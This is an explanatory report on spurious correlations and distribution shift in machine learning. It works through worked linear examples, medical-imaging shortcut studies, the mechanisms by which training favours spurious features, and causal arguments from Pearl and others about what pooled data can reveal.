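# Whether purely associative learning avoids spurious correlations that shift at deployment

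## What are associative learning, spurious correlations and shifts at deployment?

In machine learning, associative learning means fitting a model to statistical associations in data without accounting for what causes what. An algorithm takes examples, each with an input (such as a photograph or a patient's record) and a label (the animal in the photograph or the patient's diagnosis), and adjusts the model until it predicts the labels well. Any property of the input that helps the prediction is a feature. Some features help only because of how the examples happened to be collected, and they may stop helping or begin to mislead at deployment, when people use the model elsewhere. The correlation between such a feature and the label is loosely called spurious, and a change between the training data and the data at deployment is called a distribution shift.

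The standard example of a spurious correlation is the one between cows and pasture. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed a commercial image recogniser's output on three photographs. The recogniser labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. It missed the cows in one seaside picture, and in another seaside picture its most specific label for them was "mammal". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) built a thought experiment on this. If most pictures of cows show pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, a network can reach a low training error by using the landscape and ignoring the animal, a kind of decision rule called a shortcut.

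### Ordinary training and environments

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training examples and picks the function with the smallest average error on them. With enough data, the result approaches the mean of the label given the input, E[Y|X], under squared error, and the conditional probability P(Y|X) under the usual classification loss. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) describes learning as working out a conditional distribution from data. That description applies equally to any association between input and label, whatever the reason for it.

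The theory behind ERM assumes that new data are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Its usual guarantees cover accuracy on such data, called in-distribution accuracy, but not accuracy on data from other distributions, called out-of-distribution accuracy.

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and one where 90% do. Suppose that both countries contribute equally many pictures and that camels stand on sand in the same proportions. The rule "green means cow" is then right for 85% of the pooled pictures, but wrong for every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the model handles worst,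 which is zero for this rule. The change from 80% to 90% suggests that the background is unreliable, but pooling the pictures hides that change. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely and deliberately pool data in this way when they shuffle examples from different sources before splitting them into training and test sets.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a controlled experiment with pictures of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, then trained convolutional networks on them. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. The networks scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same watermark pattern, 0.79 on pictures where half of each class had the watermark, and 0.86 on pictures with no watermarks.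 Networks trained on the balanced pictures scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. The watermark therefore helped as long as the pattern stayed the same, and an in-distribution test would have ranked the more fragile networks first.

Natural shifts are messier. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from ten fixed cameras. Its error rate was 19% on other days at the same cameras and 41% at nine new cameras. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The rate still more than doubled at the new sites, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

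### Causes, effects and kinds of shift

Researchers often use a structural causal model to specify which relations should hold when the environment changes. The model gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes, called its causal parents, plus independent noise. The equations run only from cause to effect. In Cho's example, the force of a push determines where a book ends up on a desk, but moving the book doesn't change the force. An intervention replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

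A model can predict well from a correlation that isn't causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the old example of storks, whose numbers correlate with human birth rates. A model may predict births fairly well from the stork count, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate. Probabilities alone also don't show which variable causes the other because, as Cho notes, Bayes' rule lets us reverse the arrow between two variables without changing their joint distribution.

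The direction of causation still matters for prediction. An anticausal feature is an effect of the label, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image, so a digit classifier infers a cause from its effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that classifiers seem to face problems of this kind more often than the reverse. The direction is sometimes debatable. In a review labeled for sentiment, one could argue that the writer's opinion caused the text or that the text caused the annotator's label.

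Two shifts can look alike in the data but affect a predictor differently. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In the other kind of shift, the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), changes. Schölkopf and colleagues tie this distinction to causal direction by assuming that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each value of the cause occurs. If the inputs cause the label, a change in P(X) then gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds that we should expect this invariance only when the inputs cause the label.

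When a model predicts in the anticausal direction, from effect to cause, the best prediction can change even if the cause produces the effect exactly as before. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, a patient with the symptom is sick with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. In a clinic where one patient in ten is sick, that probability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. Even pure covariate shift can hurt in practice, because a model fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training inputs were common.

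### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues supply an example small enough to work by hand. All noise terms are independent and have mean zero:

- X1 is noise with variance 10.
- Y, the label, is X1 plus noise N with variance 10.
- X2 is Y plus noise M with variance 1.

X1 is the causal parent of Y, and X2 is an anticausal feature. The variances of X1, Y and X2 are 10, 20 and 21. X1 has covariance 10 with both Y and X2, and X2 has covariance 20 with Y. Least squares looks for weights a and b such that aX1 + bX2 comes closest to Y, and these must satisfy

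10a + 10b = 10 and 10a + 21b = 20.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 11b = 10, so b = 10/11 and a = 1/11, which puts nearly all the weight on the effect. The prediction is X1 + (10/11)N + (10/11)M, which misses Y by N/11 − (10/11)M. The mean squared error is therefore (10 + 100)/121 ≈ 0.91. A predictor that uses X1 alone, with weight 1, misses Y by N and has a mean squared error of 10.

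Now let an intervention replace the equation for X2, so that X2 becomes −Y plus M. The framework of Arjovsky and colleagues permits this, since it allows any change to the equations of the inputs that keeps the causal graph free of cycles. The old weights now miss Y by (20/11)X1 + (21/11)N − (10/11)M, and the mean squared error is

(400 × 10 + 441 × 10 + 100 × 1)/121 = 8510/121 ≈ 70.3.

The error of X1 alone is still 10. Someone who ignored both inputs and always guessed zero would have an error of 20, so the regression that won in training has become much worse than no model at all. Other shifts treat it more kindly:

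| Predictor | As in training | Variance of X1 raised to 100 | Variances of X1 and N raised to 20 | X2 changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1/11 + 10·X2/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 70.3 |
| X1 alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Always zero | 20 | 110 | 40 | 20 |

The case with both variances at 20 is the second training environment in the original example. A least-squares fit there would give weights of 1/21 and 20/21, whereas the best weight for X1 alone is 1 in both environments. X1 alone is therefore an invariant predictor, meaning that its decision rule is optimal in every training environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training objective that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, penalizes features whose best use differs between environments. However, invariance alone doesn't make a predictor good, since always guessing zero is also invariant.

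### What "spurious" means

Statisticians traditionally call a correlation spurious when it arises by chance or from a common cause, rather than from one variable causing the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that shows the problem with this definition. The moon's phase drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so tides and moonlight correlate although neither causes the other. This correlation is spurious by the traditional definition, but it is a lasting natural regularity that could be used to predict tides fairly well. Conversely, a causal relation can be unstable, since the mechanism that produces the label may change.

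Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "spurious" differently, for a correlation that they do not expect to hold in the future as it held in the past. By that definition, the correlation between a label and one of its effects need not be spurious. If the variance of X1 rises to 100 in the linear example and the other equations stay the same, least squares returns the same weights, 1/11 and 10/11, with the same error of 0.91. The weight on X2 is therefore stable under this shift when the model also uses X1. When X2 is the only predictor, its best weight changes slightly, from 20/21 to 110/111.

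Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, proved a general version for interventions that leave the label's own equation unchanged. They looked for the set of predictors with the lowest squared error among those whose relation to the label holds in every environment. This set contains the label's causal parents, any direct effect of the label that is neither intervened on nor downstream of another direct effect that is intervened on, and the other parents of those included effects. If interventions hit every variable except the label, only the causal parents remain. Using only the causes is therefore right for the harshest shifts, but under milder ones it can discard stable predictors that would reduce the error.

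Another usage makes spuriousness a matter of judgement. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. Their example is a model that predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, which an analyst may well dislike. But enthusiasm can affect helpfulness if enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews. It can also correlate with helpfulness without affecting it, if book buyers write kinder reviews and also vote reviews helpful more readily. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst and the application to determine whether either dependence counts as spurious.

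Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, goes further and argues that no meaningful definition of a spurious correlation is possible without domain knowledge. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may go with praise. A reader knows that other people might dislike pizza and that hardly anyone uses "amazing" as a complaint, but can't learn this from the correlation alone. Eisenstein also suggests that the causal and stability readings often agree because a shift usually disturbs only a few parts of a system, and how often things occur together is more likely to change than what words mean. This tendency is plausible, though the tides are an exception.

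Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 4% used a causal definition of spuriousness. They found that 44% treated it as a failure to generalize and 36% as irrelevance to the task, with some papers doing both. In the rest of this report, a spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes in some environments of interest. A stable feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across those environments. Neither term implies that using the feature is always a mistake. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces an image benchmark, points out that people rely on context too and says the harm arises when the background alone triggers the prediction.

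### The question

Under these definitions, whether a correlation is spurious depends largely on which environments are "of interest". X2 is stable if only the spread of X1 varies, but badly misleading if its own sign can flip, and training data from a single environment are identical in both cases. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which distributions a model should generalize to. No model can be expected to generalize to all of them, because every correlation fails under some conceivable distribution.

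Learners also differ in the information they have, which may be only pooled examples, a record of the environment each example came from, a causal graph, or a few labelled examples from deployment. Full causal knowledge may not be necessary. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) argues that a set of predictors that is stable across environments is worth seeking even when nobody can establish a causal interpretation. The question is therefore which learners avoid failures like the sign flip, given what information and under which shifts. An answer must also consider accuracy when nothing shifts, since a learner that gives up X2 then has eleven times the error.

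## Does ordinary training rely on spurious features, and why?

Models fitted by ordinary training do rely on spurious features, and some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

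A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. It scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, about the same as networks trained on just that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). So pooling the data hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within a hospital. The high combined score came largely from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and a rule that ignores the X-ray and uses only the hospital's pneumonia rate scores 0.861.

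The network could do this because the hospital is easy to recognise from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. But covering the token would probably not have hidden the hospital. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

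They then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia directly. Five training cohorts each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
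| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the original hospitals and the wider the gap between its performance there and in Indiana. The gap is well established, but the decline in Indiana is less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores, 0.732 and 0.641, overlap. In the original, unadjusted data, the pooled network scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network (0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756). The shortcut clearly made the network look better than it was, but it is harder to tell from these data whether it also made the network worse elsewhere.

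Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their images apart without error. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use differences between the scanners to help predict pneumonia.

### COVID-19 and later cases

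The first COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem, because their developers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a training set, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. They estimated that the resulting models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. To check the cause, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

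DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on positioning could still do well on the outside test. Careful data collection seems to help prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for specific shortcuts. In COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label. The three datasets curated by medical professionals showed no such shortcuts.

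Even machines of the same model leave recognisable traces in their images. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends light pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. They found distinct noise patterns in four devices of one type. Even after they corrected the known artifacts in patient images from two of the devices, a network identified the device perfectly. It still had an AUROC of 0.98 when it saw only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

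They then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on data where device and disease had a correlation of −0.5. If both devices and both diagnoses are equally common, three in four patients fit this pattern. The classifier did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, and its AUROC declined steadily as the correlation weakened and reversed. A classifier trained without the correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets. When the training correlation was perfect, the classifier's predictions depended only on the device.

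Pathology slides carry similar traces of their origin. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many slides and then reused for various tasks. The models' internal representations predicted the medical centre more accurately than the tissue source or the cancer type. Biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one model, and only slightly. Classifiers built on these representations tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre.

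### When the stable feature leaves doubt

The pneumonia result follows from ordinary statistical prediction. An X-ray often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, and the hospital's pneumonia rate is then real evidence about a patient from one of the training hospitals. The labels also differed slightly in meaning, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. P(Y|X) in the pooled data therefore depends on the hospital's traces in the image, and more data from the same hospitals would only make the model better at using them. X2 received most of the weight in the linear example for the same reason.

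A cow's shape, by contrast, is normally enough to tell it from a camel. It is less obvious why a model would use the pasture at all, given that its training pictures include some cows on sand. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied this question in tasks that they made as easy as possible:

- The stable features determine the label perfectly, and a linear rule can read it off them.
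- Their distribution is the same in every environment.
- The spurious feature takes two values in training, like green and yellow backgrounds.
- Within each class, the background is independent of the stable features.
- The stable and spurious features reach the model as separate inputs.

In the simplest such task, ordinary training should ignore the background. Cows are labeled +1 and camels −1, the shape feature equals the label, and the background is +1 for pasture and −1 for desert. A linear rule computes a × shape + b × background and predicts "cow" if the score is positive. If gradient descent runs indefinitely on such separable data with the usual losses, it approaches the maximum-margin rule, which has the smallest weights (here the smallest a² + b²) of all rules whose score has the right sign and a size of at least 1 on every training example.

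Animals on their usual background require a + b ≥ 1, and animals on the other background require a − b ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 1 and b = 0. This holds however rare the second group is, as long as it has at least one example. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why real training departs from this result.

### Geometric skew

Real pictures differ in how clearly they show the animal's shape. A large group of examples will usually include some very unclear ones, and a small group may include none. Suppose that the least clear animals on their usual background have a shape score of only 0.5 in the direction of the right label, while the few animals on the unusual background all score at least 2. The two conditions are now

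0.5a + b ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1.

A rule that ignores the background needs a = 2 for the unclear pictures to reach the threshold, so a² + b² is 4. But the weights a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 satisfy both conditions exactly, and their squares sum to 1. This is the maximum-margin rule. The background helps the common examples reach the threshold, and the rare examples need only a modest weight on shape. The rule classifies every training picture correctly, but it gives an unclear picture of a cow on sand a score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 and so labels it a camel.

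Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew and measure it with a ratio r. The numerator is the size of the smallest weights on stable features that fit the minority examples alone, and the denominator is the size of the smallest such weights that fit all the examples. They prove that the background weight b satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which allows b to be anywhere from 0 to 3. The bounds are more informative at extreme values of r. If r is 0.01, b is at least 0.8, so reversing the background shifts the score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any example that was only just past the threshold. If r is 0.9, b is at most about 0.11.

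The argument depends on larger datasets requiring larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but did not prove it. They suspect it happens because larger samples contain harder examples. They tested the consequence by training a maximum-margin classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images with an added background feature. They raised the share of training images where background and class agreed from 50% to 100%, and fully reversed the relation in the test images. Test accuracy fell as the training correlation grew.

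Similar failures occurred in deep networks. When a coloured line in CIFAR-10 images correlated with the class during training, a network's accuracy fell by about 10 points or more once the correlation was gone. In another experiment, most pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by about 20 points or more when all the test pictures were green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking at the pictures would not notice.

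### Statistical skew

The second mechanism appears even in the task where the maximum-margin rule ignores the background, because training stops after finitely many steps. Let p be the share of training examples with the usual background, and start both weights at zero. Every example then has the same loss, so gradient descent initially moves each weight in proportion to its feature's average association with the label. This association is 1 for the shape weight a and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the background weight b. With p = 0.9, the background weight initially grows 80% as fast as the shape weight.

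We can follow the rest of the training by hand if the loss is exponential, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss. Examples on the unusual background soon have a larger loss than the others, and they pull b down. The two pulls on b balance when

p·e^(−b) = (1 − p)·e^b, which gives b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, the background weight stays near 1.10 and becomes less important only relative to the shape weight, which keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic because the gradients shrink as the model improves. After time t, the shape weight is roughly ln(0.6t), where one unit of time is one step at a learning rate of 1. It takes about 100,000 units before the background weight is 10% of the shape weight, and about 6 billion before it is 5%.

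Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the stable part shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The ratio shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

In this small example the leftover background weight is fairly harmless because it is always smaller than the shape weight. The model still classifies a cow on ordinary sand as a cow. It makes a mistake only if the background is much more vivid than in training or the animal's shape is much less clear. Statistical skew on its own is therefore a weaker threat than geometric skew, at least in linear models.

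Both skews usually occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate this one. They made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature aligned with the label and one with it reversed, and used this set as the control. They then made an unbalanced set by duplicating the aligned images until these outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin rule stays the same and any difference must come from the training process. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the strength and direction of the spurious feature.

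Balancing a dataset may therefore not be enough. Repeating the rare examples removes the statistical skew but doesn't add the difficult examples of cows on sand that were missing. The linear models in these easy tasks don't rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present.

### Simplicity bias and model size

Another common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit simple patterns rather than complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Either half was enough to determine the label. Several standard networks classified nearly all the test images correctly, but they had learned the digits and practically nothing about the vehicles. Randomizing only the digits reduced accuracy to about chance, while randomizing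 only the vehicles made almost no difference.

Neither half of those images was spurious in the training data, since both predicted the label perfectly. The demonstration also doesn't explain every case of reliance on spurious features, because Nagarajan and colleagues found that training can use one that is no simpler than the stable feature. In their tasks, a linear rule can use either the stable feature or the background, and training puts weight on the background even though it is less reliable. Training relies more on a spurious feature when it is simpler to learn than the stable one.

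Model size may also matter. A model is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained models of increasing size on two image datasets. In one, the type of bird correlated with a land or water background, and in the other, hair colour correlated with gender. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training. Once the models were large enough to fit all the training data, making them larger lowered average error on new images but raised error on the worst group. Discarding examples from the common groups worked better than giving the rare ones extra weight.

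They propose that large models tend towards solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. A model that uses the background has to memorize only the exceptions, while one that uses a noisy stable feature has to memorize its errors in every group. This is close to geometric skew, where the background correctly classifies the majority and leaves a smaller set to fit. It also fits the observation about duplicates, since giving some examples more weight doesn't change the maximum-margin rule once a linear model can separate them all.

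However, a small model isn't a safe choice under ordinary training. DeGrave and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 experiment with an older, simpler network and with logistic regression on fixed image features. Both lost as much performance on outside data as the large network. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the groups, whereas their own models minimized average error. The logic seems right to me, because even a small model can lower its average error by using a feature that is right for nearly all the examples.

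### When training favours the stable feature

Training doesn't always lean towards the spurious feature. In many labelling tasks, people apply the same rule to every picture wherever it comes from, so a cow on sand gets the label "cow" in every country, and any shift is a covariate shift. A model that matched P(Y|X) exactly would ignore the background wherever the training data include both combinations, so the failures come from having few examples of some combinations and from the way gradient descent fits them. But the COVID-19 set with separate sources had no positive images from the negative source, and a model can't learn from pooled data like this which feature to trust.

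Two quantities largely decide which way a linear classifier leans: how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label, and how cleanly each feature separates the classes. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a formula from earlier work that gives the accuracy for each group. Suppose that each of two features is a signal of +1 or −1, multiplied by a strength, plus normal noise with variance 1. The stable signal always matches the label, and the spurious signal matches it for a fixed share of the training examples. Choosing the linear rule with the highest training accuracy gives these results:

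| Strength of stable signal | Strength of spurious signal | Share of training examples where the signals agree | Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 92% | 70% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 98% | 28% |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 99% | 94% |

With a correlation of 95%, accuracy on the rare group is 28% when the spurious feature is clearer than the stable one, and 94% when their strengths are swapped. A strong correlation does little damage unless the spurious feature is clearer, in which case the strength of the correlation matters a great deal.

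In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used real images of buses and trucks, and raised the association between trucks and the color white in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias, but detection performance for trucks fell by 21% on the original, unbiased test images.

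The same training method can also make a classifier rely more on spurious features or more on stable ones, depending on the data. Wang and colleagues studied adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the inputs designed to mislead a classifier. They trained one classifier, altered the training data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. With one common type of perturbation, the second classifier relied more on whichever feature, spurious or stable, separated the classes more clearly. These experiments used synthetic data, in which the researchers could set how clearly each feature separated the classes.

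Reliance on spurious features also depends on what a model is trained to predict. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) attributes the hospital traces in pathology foundation models to self-supervised training, in which a network learns from the slides without medical labels. Nothing in that objective distinguishes a staining method from a tumour. Further training on pathology labels improved the models' performance on test data where the link between hospital and diagnosis had changed.

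## Can training data alone show which correlations are accidental?

Some of the failures described so far come from having too few unusual examples, or from the way gradient descent fits them. A learner that knew the exact probability of every combination of input and label would have neither problem, but it still could not tell from pooled data which features are stable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* and illustrated it with a small example.

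### Two processes that produce the same data

Each example is a picture of a digit with a binary label and two binary features, shape and colour. In the pooled data, the shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and the colour matches it in 85%. At least two processes could have produced these data, each with two environments of equal size:

- Shape is stable. A coin toss sets the shape, and the label copies it with probability 0.75. The colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.
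- Colour is stable. A coin toss sets the colour, and the label copies it with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of pictures of each kind:

| What matches the label | Shape stable, env. 1 | Shape stable, env. 2 | Colour stable, env. 1 | Colour stable, env. 2 | Pooled, either process |
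|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Ordinary training has access only to the last column, where following colour is the most accurate rule. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time at deployment. If shape is the stable feature, the colour rule drops from 85% accuracy to 10%, while a shape rule keeps its 75%. If colour is the stable feature, the colour rule keeps its 85% and the shape rule drops to 10%. An algorithm gets the same training data in both cases, so it can't reliably pick the stable feature in both. More data would make the figures in the last column more precise but wouldn't show which feature is stable.

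The theorem extends this swap to pooled data in general. Call the stable feature V, the spurious feature S and the label Y. We can build a second process that draws S first, then Y from P(Y|S), and finally V from P(V|Y,S). The chain rule of probability guarantees the same joint distribution, since

P(S) · P(Y|S) · P(V|Y,S) = P(V,S,Y).

In the new process, S is the causal parent of the label and V comes last, so a later change could alter V without affecting how the label arises. If there are several stable features, swapping one of them is enough. The new process may be far-fetched, because the proof allows any mechanism, but rejecting it for that reason requires knowledge that the pooled data don't contain.

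### The experiment with swapped roles

Lin and colleagues then tested several training methods on images. They used coloured MNIST, a benchmark from Arjovsky and colleagues that follows the first process, and built a counterpart called MCOLOR that follows the second. In both test sets, the spurious feature matched the label in 10% of images.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, coloured MNIST (shape stable) | Test accuracy, MCOLOR (colour stable) |
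|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training did well on MCOLOR because the more predictive feature happened to be the stable one. EIIL, which infers the environments from pooled data, did well on coloured MNIST but failed on MCOLOR. Learning from failure (LfF) gives extra weight to examples that a shallow network gets wrong, on the assumption that limited models learn shortcuts. LfF scored lower than ordinary training on MCOLOR, where the easy feature is the stable one, and also did badly on coloured MNIST, where its assumption seems to fit. Only IRM, which had the true environment labels, came close to the best achievable accuracy on both.

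These datasets are artificial, so they can't be used to estimate how often the easy feature is the stable one in practice. But they show that a method can succeed on a benchmark because its assumptions match the designer's choice of which feature to make spurious.

### Pearl's argument

The two processes disagree about what would happen if someone repainted the digits before they got their labels. The labels would stay the same if shape is stable, and would tend to follow the new colours if colour is stable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that no purely statistical learner can answer questions of this kind. He distinguishes three levels:

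1. Association concerns what we learn from seeing something, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, P(y|x).
2. Intervention concerns what happens if we do something, such as doubling a price. Pearl writes this as P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets X to x.
3. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

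In Pearl's causal hierarchy, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales data, for example, can't be used to work out the effect of doubling a price, because earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions. Pearl adds that a cleverer training objective doesn't help, because a system that only optimizes some property of the observed data stays at the first level, association.

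*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which the first two levels, association and intervention, lead to opposite conclusions about a drug. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this example.

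A second example shows why the data can't settle the matter. Suppose that treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, with a quarter of the patients in each of the four combinations. The treatment may do nothing, in which case half the patients would recover if everyone took it. Or it may work for only the untreated patients who stayed ill, in which case three quarters would recover. The records would be the same in both cases.

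The causal hierarchy theorem makes this general. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost any structural causal model, there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects of some intervention. Similarly, knowing the effects of interventions is usually not enough to determine counterfactuals. A causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) similarly uses topology to show that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a topologically negligible set of models.

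### How far the argument reaches

Pearl also claims that robustness to a changed environment requires a causal model, because associations don't show which mechanisms the change has affected. This claim goes further than the theorem. A predictor only needs features whose relation to the label holds under the shifts that actually occur, which doesn't require forecasting the effect of every intervention.

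*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents the stronger claim as a theorem that any algorithm with guarantees on new distributions must at least implicitly encode causal structure. The proof treats as causal every feature whose relation to the label doesn't change. In the earlier linear example, however, X2 was an effect of the label, yet it remained useful when only the spread of X1 changed. The theorem is therefore convincing for very broad classes of shift, but not for narrower ones.

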